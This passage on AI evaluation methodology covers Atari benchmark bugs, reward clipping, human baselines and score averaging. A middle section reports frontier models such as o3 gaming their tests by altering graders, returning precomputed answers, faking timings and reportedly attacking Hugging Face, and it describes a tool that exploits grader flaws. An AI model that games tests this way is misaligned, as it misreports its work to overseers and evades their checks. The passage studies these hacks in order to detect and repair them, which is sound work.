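Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on each of eight games. One of the Q\*bert networks finished the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million points by the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. The researchers call this an in-game bug and do not know its cause.

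The trick often failed. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes, which differed only in the random delay at the start. The average was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. Probably no episode scored close to the average. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so a table of averages would have made one agent look about 16 times as good as the next best.

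Because the result depended on the starting delay, the exploit probably needs precise timing, like the Q\*bert bug that Machado and colleagues describe. If so, sticky actions would make it work less often but wouldn't remove it from the game. The surest way to find such an exploit is to watch the agent play, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did.

Bugs can also lower a score. In the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge, a player on the last life cannot move on to the next level, although the original game allows it. Ecoffet and colleagues encountered this bug with the version of Go-Explore that learns to travel back to earlier places. The agent lost no points for dying, so it learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. It then often reached the end of the level on its last life and got stuck. For this version, the team ended each episode at the first death,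 which avoided the bug without making the game easier.

### Reward loops and clipped rewards

In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The loop in Bank Heist scored much less than good play, so the agent did badly even by the game's own score. It had found a small, steady source of points early in training and never moved on to a better strategy.

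Another agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a higher-scoring loop in Q\*bert. It stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn another, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. The game's rules reward this behaviour without any bug, even though a person would say the agent has stopped playing the game.

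Researchers introduced another mismatch by clipping rewards. A typical reward is 1 point in some games and over 1,000 in others, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. The usual solution was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. An agent trained this way prefers several small rewards to a single large one.

The effect was clearest in Bowling, where Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid strikes and spares. A perfect series of strikes brings one reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down pins one at a time brings a reward of 1 for each pin. Testers then judged the agent by the full game score, which it had not been trained to maximize, so a low score was weak evidence of whether the agent could have learned to bowl strikes.

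For Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues replaced clipping with scaling. They multiplied every reward in a game by

m = 10/μ

where μ is the average size of the discounted future reward along the action lists found in the search phase. This puts all games on a similar scale, but a strike is still worth far more than a pin. The resulting networks averaged 260 points in Bowling, compared with 69 for the best earlier agent and 160 for an average human. Scaling can't take all the credit, because the search phase, which used the game's real score, had already found action lists worth 247 points.

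Most agents have no search phase to reveal the size of the rewards in advance. For these agents, Toromanoff and colleagues suggest two alternatives: shrinking large values with a reversible formula, or adjusting the scale as the agent learns.

Training on the full score doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the main goal either. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and their agents focused on whatever earned the most points, sometimes neglecting the game's objective. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear so it could kill them for points. It could not detect when the invincibility had run out.

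### Counters that roll over

When Toromanoff and colleagues first trained Rainbow on Asterix, its score climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million. The agent was in fact playing almost perfectly. The game's counter returns to zero at a million, and since the ALE calculates rewards from changes in the score, it reported a reward of about minus a million. The result was

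recorded score = true score − 1,000,000 × number of rollovers

An agent that scores 1,100,000 is therefore recorded as scoring 100,000 and ranks below a weaker agent that scores 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recognised it in the published Asterix results for Ape-X and Rainbow.

Their repair is to have the software treat any loss much larger than 1,000 as a rollover and ignore it, since no genuine reward in the 61 games they tested is below −1,000.

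Ecoffet and colleagues found and patched a fault that kept the ALE from recording scores above a million in Montezuma's Revenge. No earlier agent had scored enough to trigger it. After the patch, their best networks averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record. When the team also removed the time limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play, enough for the score counter to roll over 40 times.

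Judging from the published figures, the counter probably also limited scores in Frostbite, Q\*bert, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. In Go-Explore's search phase, the average best scores in these four games were between 999,900 and 999,998, and they are unlikely to have all stopped just short of a million by chance. The averages were similar in the two games where the fault is known, at 999,500 in Asterix and 999,999 in Video Pinball.

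### Independent games and their limits

These bugs don't refute the ALE developers' argument for using games made by outsiders. Nobody put the fault into Q\*bert to help evolution strategies.

The Atari games show that a test can be free of experimenter's bias and still be easy to exploit. Their designers wrote the scoring rules for people, who play for fun and notice when a counter returns to zero. They had no reason to prepare for a program that plays hundreds of millions of frames and keeps whatever raises the score. Also, only the games themselves were independent of the researchers, who added the clipping that spoiled Bowling and the software that misread Asterix.

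Repairing a benchmark reintroduces the researcher's judgement. Ecoffet and colleagues made a change to the ALE that raised their own agent's recorded score. The change is easy to defend because it makes the recorded score match the points won, which anyone can check. Ending episodes at the first death was more of a judgement call, since it applied to one version of one algorithm. In general, researchers should publish a patch and rerun competing agents with it before comparing scores.

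SWE-bench has a similar weakness. It uses tests that software developers wrote to catch mistakes in honest attempts at a fix. The developers had little reason to guard against code written only to pass the tests.

### When the model attacks the grader

An Atari agent could only choose among 18 joystick actions, so it could affect its score only by playing the game. A coding agent can create files, run commands and change other programs, often on the same machine as the grader.

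METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases from tests of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, it found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, it altered the grader to give every answer full marks.

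How often this happened depended heavily on the test. An early version of o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research and development, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one task o3 hacked every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. (Wang and colleagues apply a figure of more than 30% to both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR had not measured overall rates for other models.)

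METR's counts of hacks are probably too low. On RE-Bench, its researchers read the runs with unusually high scores, and then every run on the kinds of task where they had found hacks. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so for those METR used another model to flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR compared the two methods on a separate set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two hacks, the model alone flagged two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more.

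METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It added different sentences to a task about speeding up a training program, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
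|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per version, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

Unlike the Bank Heist agent, o3 apparently had some idea of what a designer intended. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". METR also paid people to do its tasks, with a bonus for good scores, and knows of only one who hacked in a similar way. But people could cheat in easier ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

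Newer models still hack. Rogero cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Two studies found that more capable models generally hack more often, though each found one family of models that was an exception. A third study found the opposite.

### Eight kinds of flaw

To find such weaknesses before a model does, Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. The table pairs each class with a precaution from their 30-question checklist.

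| Flaw | What goes wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | Grade outside the agent's machine |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solutions | Keep solutions off the agent's machine |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text that the agent wrote as if it were a program | Treat the agent's output only as data |
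| Instructions to a model grader | The agent's answer can tell the grading model what to decide | Mark off the answer and remove instructions from it |
| Weak text matching | A wrong answer passes because it contains the right words | Test the grader with wrong answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Run an agent that does nothing |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on a result that the agent could have altered | Verify the grading files before use |
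| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | Grant only what each task needs |

An agent that returns empty answers should fail every task in a benchmark, and any task it passes has a faulty grader. Running such an agent is an old precaution, much like running the simple baselines that exposed the scoring flaw in Tennis.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, an earlier list published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, has two main requirements. Task validity means that solving a task requires the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent solved the task. According to Wang and colleagues, manual inspection with this checklist revealed that benchmarks had overestimated performance by up to 100%.

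Checking every new benchmark by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues automated the checklist with BenchJack, the tool that found the leaked answers in WebArena. Its coding agent first maps how the benchmark grades tasks and where the grader uses something the tested model could control. It then looks for each of the eight flaws. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. This program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

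BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which have about 8,600 tasks in total and cover programming, web browsing, desktop software and computer networks. On nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified and its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, it got a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. The tenth, AgentBench, combines several kinds of task, and no single exploit worked on all of them.

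Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but they and misplaced trust in the agent's output caused most of the exploits that worked on nearly every task.

These scores show what a determined attacker could do, and ordinary models hack far less often. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, and found exploits for 9 of its 112 tasks. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing solutions from five of the best models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard and judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong.

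A weak grader is more dangerous in an alignment evaluation, because the grader is often a model reading a transcript that the tested model largely wrote. If the tested model can influence the verdict through that text, it may appear safer than it is.

### Attack and repair before release

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. After each successful attack, a second coding agent patched the benchmark, and BenchJack tried again. With some checks that Rajan recommends, the full procedure is as follows:

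1. List everything the grader reads, and mark what the tested model could change.
2. Run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it fails every task.
3. Let an attacker with the same access as the tested model try to pass without doing the tasks.
4. Compare each successful attack with the official solution, to make sure that it is really wrong.
5. Repair the flaw. Confirm that the attack now fails and that correct solutions still pass.
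6. Start a new attack on the repaired version, and repeat until the attacker finds nothing.

The last step is essential. After one round of patches, almost none of Wang and colleagues' original exploits worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly vulnerable. In benchmarks like these, where the agent can interfere with the environment that produces its grade, an attacker can get around one patch after another. To prevent this, the designers would have to separate the agent from that environment.

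Wang and colleagues continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded well. After three rounds, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. This is a good result, but these four had a sound basic design, and the other six would probably not have done as well. WebArena and OSWorld may also still have flaws that BenchJack did not find.

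Rajan's experiments on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified show how much the attacker matters. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a solution passed its tests but behaved differently from the official one. Some of these solutions may be legitimate alternatives, so the last column counts only those that differ on a case described in the original problem report.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Differs on a described case |
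|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, official solution hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The newer model found more than twice as many hackable tasks in the same set. Its figures are averages over three runs. In the second row, it found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run but 35 across all three, so repeating an attack with the same model also helps. A benchmark that withstood last year's models may not withstand this year's, and testers should state which model they used as the attacker.

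An attacker can also report legitimate solutions as hacks. The first two attackers saw part of the official solution and had to avoid it. When Rajan hid it, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" were the official solution.

Some grader flaws are easier to find without an attacker. On a set of scientific tasks, an agent spent up to an hour attacking each one and failed on all 61 that it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 tasks, spoiled them in simple ways, such as adding noise or shuffling the rows, and submitted them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. This method can reveal which errors a grader misses even when an attacker finds no shortcut that a model could take.

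Fixing a benchmark can introduce new errors. Rajan had a model write additional tests to block the exploits and ran them on the official solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the official solution. Adding these tests unchecked would have made the benchmark fail models for correct work. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would make a model look less capable than it is.

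Using another model as a judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A test must at least accept the official solution, but a test that does so can still reject a correct solution that takes a different approach. Testers should therefore try several honest solutions, preferably by different people or models.

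Even a thorough repair leaves some flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits for 23. For each one, Rajan wrote a test that the official solution passes and the exploit fails. In this part of the study, models alone judged which solutions were wrong, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

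### How to record a hacked run

If a model passes a test by changing the grader, the pass is not evidence that the model has the skill being tested. METR looks for successful hacks and excludes them from the capability results it reports. Different ways of excluding them give different results.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to reach the protected file on the practice network. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40, and hacks the grader in 20. Its success rate is 60% if the grader hacks count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the tester drops them. We don't know how many of those 20 attempts would have succeeded if the model had been unable to hack the grader, so its real success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

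A tester who drops the hacked runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others. This is doubtful, because models may turn to hacking when they are stuck. Rogero cites a study in which models that did not hack ordinary tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. The best solution is to fix the flaw and run the test again. Until then, the tester should report the whole range, and anyone deciding on safeguards should plan for the upper end.

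If a model cheats often enough, the range of estimates of its ability becomes too wide to be useful. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested with the same setup, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

The same runs are useful evidence about behaviour, so a tester should keep them and report them separately. The record should include failed attempts, which reveal as much about a model's tendencies as successful ones. METR found many of them when it read every run on a task. The record should also include what the model was told, since a hack after an explicit ban is more worrying than one the instructions didn't rule out. METR notes that a model may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome, especially a cybersecurity test that asks it to hack something.

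Some cases are hard to classify. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the machine, as if they were stored there, but they weren't. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model had probably learned the habit by hacking in training, but acknowledged that it might not really be cheating.

A hack can also reveal a dangerous capability that the test was not designed to measure. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Any scores obtained that way would not measure the intended skills, but the attack was strong evidence that the models could break into real systems and would do so without being asked.

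METR warns that using such records in training to penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking also rewards the hacks that the monitor misses, and that the model may learn to hide its reasoning. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those instead. If a model stops hacking openly after being penalised for it, testers need to look more closely, because it may only have become harder to catch.

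## Human baselines and the meaning of "superhuman"

Even a correctly recorded score means little without something to compare it with. Four hundred points is an excellent result in Breakout and a very poor one in Asterix. To put all games on one scale, Atari researchers compare the agent with a random player and with a person:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the human-normalized scale, random play is 0% and the human player's score is 100%. Subtracting the random score matters because even random play earns points in some games. In Video Pinball, it earns more than 15,000 points.

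For Breakout, Toromanoff and colleagues list a random score of 1.5 and a human score of 30.5. An agent with 400 points therefore gets

(400 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5) = 398.5 / 29 ≈ 1,374%

Small differences in the human score change this figure a lot. If the person had averaged 27.9 points and the random player 1.6, the same 400 points would give 1,515%. Using the world record of 864 points as the human score gives 398.5 / 862.5, or about 46%, so the choice of person determines whether the same agent counts as 14 times as good as a human or less than half as good.

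### One tester with two hours of practice

In most Atari research, "human" means one professional games tester employed by the DQN team. Castro mentions this in a footnote and notes that most researchers still report scores on this scale.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe the conditions in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), the paper that presented DQN. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score was the average score across those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, without sound, and could not pause the game or save a position.

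DQN, by contrast, trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days, more than 450 times as long as the tester practised. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because Castro reports that newer agents reach superhuman scores after just under two hours of play. The comparison still favours people in another way, since they already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points, but collecting the fuel keeps the player in the game. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents don't recognise fuel as useful and soon die.

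The tester was also much better at some games than others. The last column of this table gives the tester's score on a scale where the world record is 100%, calculated from the scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list. Skiing scores are negative because they measure time taken.

| Game | Random | Tester | World record | Tester as share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −16,268 | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% |
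| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 0.2% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

A score of 100% is therefore close to perfect play in Skiing but barely better than random play in Video Pinball. The highest possible score in Pong is only 118%, because the tester nearly always won. In Double Dunk, a score of 24 equals 1,936%, because the tester scored only 2.2 points more than random play.

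Games in which the tester did badly can dominate an average. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) reports that an agent called GDI-H³ averaged 9,621% over 57 games. In James Bond it scored 620,780 points against the tester's 303, which works out at 226,717%. That game accounts for about 41% of the average. An improvement in James Bond could outweigh failures in many other games, even though the percentage is so high partly because the tester scored low.

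### World records as the baseline

Toromanoff and colleagues described the usual baseline as a beginner's score and proposed replacing it with world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records. They found records for 58 of their 61 games. The formula stays the same, except that the world record replaces the tester's score.

| Player | Median, tester = 100% | Median, record = 100% |
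|---|---|---|
| Tester | 100% | about 2% |
| Rainbow, as published | about 200% | 4.2% |
| World records | about 4,400% | 100% |

The tester's 2% is calculated from the 4,400% figure, and the other numbers come from Toromanoff and colleagues. Rainbow was twice as good as the tester in a typical game, but both were near the bottom of the range of human play. Under the stricter SABER rules, Rainbow's median score was less than 3% of the way from random play to the record, and in more than half of the games it was less than 10% of the way.

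The mean is much less informative here. World records average about 99,300% on the tester's scale, but Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly 85% of that, because its record is very high and the tester scored only slightly more than random play.

World records have their own problems as a measure of human ability. A record is the best game that any specialist has submitted, often after hours of continuous play, while an agent's score is an average over many games. A fair comparison would use the specialist's average or the agent's best game. Records also depend on how many people have tried to set them. Perhaps because few people have competed at Assault, its record is only 8,647 points, well below Rainbow's published average of 14,199. For some games, Twin Galaxies lists only a time or a distance, from which Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the score.

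People vary too much for there to be a true human level, so neither scale gives one. The tester represents a capable player who has just learned the game, and the record represents the best of the game's dedicated players. Anyone who claims that an agent is superhuman should say which of the two it has beaten.

### Agent57 and its successors

In March 2020, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made the strongest claim on the tester's scale when it reported the first agent to beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual suite. Earlier agents had high averages but failed completely in a few games. MuZero, for instance, had a higher median than Agent57 (2,382% against 1,933%), but it beat the tester in only 51 games and played Venture no better than at random.

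To keep exploring in games with rare rewards, Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = game reward + β · novelty bonus

It learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and its own discount for later rewards. A separate program tracks which of them has recently scored best and chooses one for each episode. In Skiing, this program soon settled on one that gives great weight to distant rewards. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate but reports the total only at the end of the run, so an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards cannot learn to steer through the gates.

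Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the tester at Skiing. Fan objects that a superhuman agent should also learn efficiently, points out that no one has set an Atari record by playing for half a century, and suggests a limit of 200 million frames. Someone who only wants to know how well a finished agent plays can ignore training time, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use the same method where practice is slow or expensive.

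Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do, but they defend the baseline as a mark of "reasonable performance" in every game. It works fairly well for that purpose. An average can hide complete failures, but an agent that beats the baseline in every game has none. To emphasise this, they also report a capped average, which counts any score above 100% as 100%. Agent57's capped average is 100%, and MuZero's is 90%.

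Agent57's mean on the record scale is 126%, above the 100% that would match the human records, but it broke at most 22 of the 57 records. Fan counts at least 35 that none of the leading agents had broken by then. A few very high scores raised Agent57's mean, including one in James Bond that was about three times the record.

*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent, LBC, that blends three learned policies and adjusts the blend during training. It averaged 10,078% on the tester's scale and, by the paper's count, surpassed 24 world records after 1 billion frames. Fan's earlier definition counts a tie as a broken record. If the same rule applies here, the 24 include Breakout, where LBC scored exactly 864, the most the game allows.

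The two scales give very different results for Bank Heist. LBC scored 1,410 points, nearly twice the tester's 753, but covered less than 2% of the distance from random play to the record of 82,058. A rival agent called MEME broke that record with 87,793 points, yet both agents count as "superhuman" at the game on the usual scale.

The test conditions also make the count of 24 hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues did not use sticky actions, which may have helped LBC. They stopped each game after 30 minutes, which held it back in some games. In Atlantis, LBC reached 36% of the record in that time. The much weaker Rainbow-IQN, with no such limit, was still playing Atlantis after 100 hours.

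### Which humans to compare a model with

Safety evaluations also use human baselines, and their results depend just as much on who the people were. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. Their checklist asks evaluators to report details such as how they recruited people, what training and pay they offered, and which tools they allowed.

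METR's work shows why the choice of human baseline matters. For *HCAST* (2025), skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts at the software tasks, under the same conditions as the AI agents. METR bases its estimates of models' time horizons on how long such people take. But in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also gave some of its own programming work to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model that completes a task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore have a time horizon of only half an hour to two hours if maintainers set the baseline.

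How much time people get can determine whether they outscore an AI. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR compared AI agents with 61 experts on research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. Newer models would do much better, but the comparison would still depend on the time limit. The DQN team's five-minute games probably understated the human tester's ability in a similar way, since a careful player had no time to build up a large score.

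### Novices and experts in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks often define dangerous levels of capability by who a model could help. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Testing for High capability therefore requires a comparison with novices, while testing for Critical capability requires one with experts.

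A stronger baseline can be misleading here. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with only the internet, 30% complete it with a model's help, and 60% of experts complete it unaided. If a tester uses the Atari formula with unaided novices as 0% and experts as 100%, the novices with the model get

(30 − 5) / (60 − 5) ≈ 45%

With the model's help, six times as many novices succeed, though they are still less than halfway to expert level. If novices greatly outnumber experts among the people who might attempt an attack, that increase matters more than the remaining gap.

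In Atari, a weak human baseline inflated researchers' claims, and comparing agents with human world records helped correct them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the more serious error is a baseline that is too strong, because it can hide real help that the model gives a novice. A baseline can also be too weak. If the people without the model can't use a search engine, the model gets credit for information anyone could have found.

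Another problem is that the comparison group's tools improve over time. Suppose each of four successive models raises novices' success rate by five percentage points, from 5% to 25% in total. If testers always let the comparison group use the previous model, they will report four small increases that may never cross a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Comparing a model with current tools still helps estimate what one more release would add, so testers would ideally report both comparisons.

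### Trials of whether a model helps

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a controlled trial that randomly assigns some to use it and others to work without it. OpenAI ran an early one for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. On written tasks scored out of 10 for accuracy, experts with the model averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so we can't tell from the trial whether experts gained more.

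Written tests can also overstate how much a model would help people in practice. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Even if such a model gives better advice than most experts, a novice using it would still have to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work by hand.

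*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

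This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. The main measure was also too demanding to detect moderate help, because almost no one in either group finished. If a model raised the true completion rate from 5% to 15%, a trial with 75 people in each group would find a significant difference only about half the time. The trial also used models from 2025, and current ones may help more.

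### Matching the baseline to the threat

The right comparison depends on who might do the harm. For an amateur with a laboratory kit, testers should recruit untrained people and give them the time and resources an amateur would have. For a professional hacking group, testers need experienced hackers with their usual tools, and they might measure how much faster the group works with the model. For an attack by a disgruntled employee, the comparison should be with someone who already knows the network, as the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers suggests.

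Some threats can be evaluated without a human baseline. If a model breaks into a well-defended network without help, it matters little to the network's owner whether an expert would have been faster. A human comparison can still help estimate how much cheaper the attack has become, and so how many more people could afford it.

In an alignment evaluation, human behaviour is useful mainly for checking the test. If many people given the same instructions also take a forbidden shortcut, the instructions may be unclear, and a model that takes it has not necessarily shown bad intent. METR found that almost none of its paid participants hacked their tasks in the way o3 did, which makes unclear instructions a less convincing explanation for o3's behaviour. But a human average is a poor standard for passing, because a developer may run millions of copies of a model, all with the same tendencies, and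 together they could do more damage than one dishonest employee.

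## Choosing runs and averaging scores

Even with a fair baseline, researchers have to decide which results to count, because scores vary between training runs of the same agent and between tests of the same trained network. A published average for 57 games may summarise hundreds of these scores, and it can mislead depending on which scores researchers include and how they average them.

### The best of many noisy results

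Suppose a researcher tests ten equally good agents whose scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve with an average of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1,154 on average. The number of standard deviations by which the highest score exceeds the true average, on average, depends only on how many results the researcher can choose from.

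| Number of results | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This is called selection bias. In Atari research, it often came from choosing between checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. The DQN team tested its network regularly during training and then evaluated the best version, and many later researchers copied this procedure. Machado and colleagues warn that the highest score seen during training is a biased estimate of the agent's best performance. Researchers can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and publishing only the second score. In the example above, the second score would average 1,000, whichever agent the researcher had picked.

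A fresh test does not show whether the agent kept its skill. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST reached a high score early in training, but its score then fell. DQN's best score was much lower, but its play was steadier. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes of training instead of picking a checkpoint, so that an agent that peaks and then collapses scores badly. They average over the last 100 episodes and report the result at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

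That average is more useful to researchers who want to know how reliably an algorithm learns. A developer who will release a single network has less reason to care what happened later in training, and needs a fresh test of that network.

### Settings tuned on the test games

Choosing an algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns, is also a form of selection. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings on the test games and publishes the best average, the figure will be nearly two standard deviations too high. Bellemare and colleagues avoided this by tuning on five games and testing on 50 others.

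Later researchers often ignored the split. According to Machado and colleagues, some tuned their settings on the entire suite and others tuned them separately for each game. Castro reports that the split had become less common by 2025 and recommends that researchers name both sets of games, keep them separate if possible, and compare algorithms only on the test set. Even a strict split protects less than it did in 2013, because researchers have seen results on all the games for years and have kept the ideas that worked on them.

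Unequal tuning can also reverse a comparison. According to Castro, SimPLe's developers reported that their agent beat Rainbow when both had little time to train. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly for the short training period and found it significantly stronger.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Five training runs on each of 50 games take more than 1,000 days of processor time, so most researchers use only a few. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this matters on Atari 100k, a short version of the benchmark with 26 games and two to three hours of play in each. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a team with only a few runs might have published. Most earlier results on Atari 100k came from three or five runs.

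The median score varied so much between samples of runs that some published medians were far above or below what the algorithm would normally achieve. The medians became reasonably precise only with 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took 100. Comparing an algorithm called SPR with itself could show a 20% difference by chance, even with 100 runs on each side.

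Extra runs cannot correct a difference in protocol, such as the generous scoring rule that put CURL ahead of DER. Repeating that comparison 100 times would have made the wrong ranking look more certain. Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar rule accounted for much of the reported gain of another algorithm, SUNRISE.

They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On Procgen, they estimated the probability that, on a randomly chosen game, a new algorithm would beat the one it was supposed to improve on. For several published improvements the probability was only 50–70%, and for one it was 40–50%, which is no better than chance.

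### Means, medians and the interquartile mean

Suppose an agent has these eight human-normalised scores, where 1 is the human tester's level:

0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1, 3, 40

The mean is 45.2 / 8 = 5.65, which suggests an agent far better than the tester, although it beat the tester only twice. The median is 0.5, halfway between the two middle scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest:

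(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.55

Changing one score at a time shows how the three measures differ.

| Scores | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.65 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
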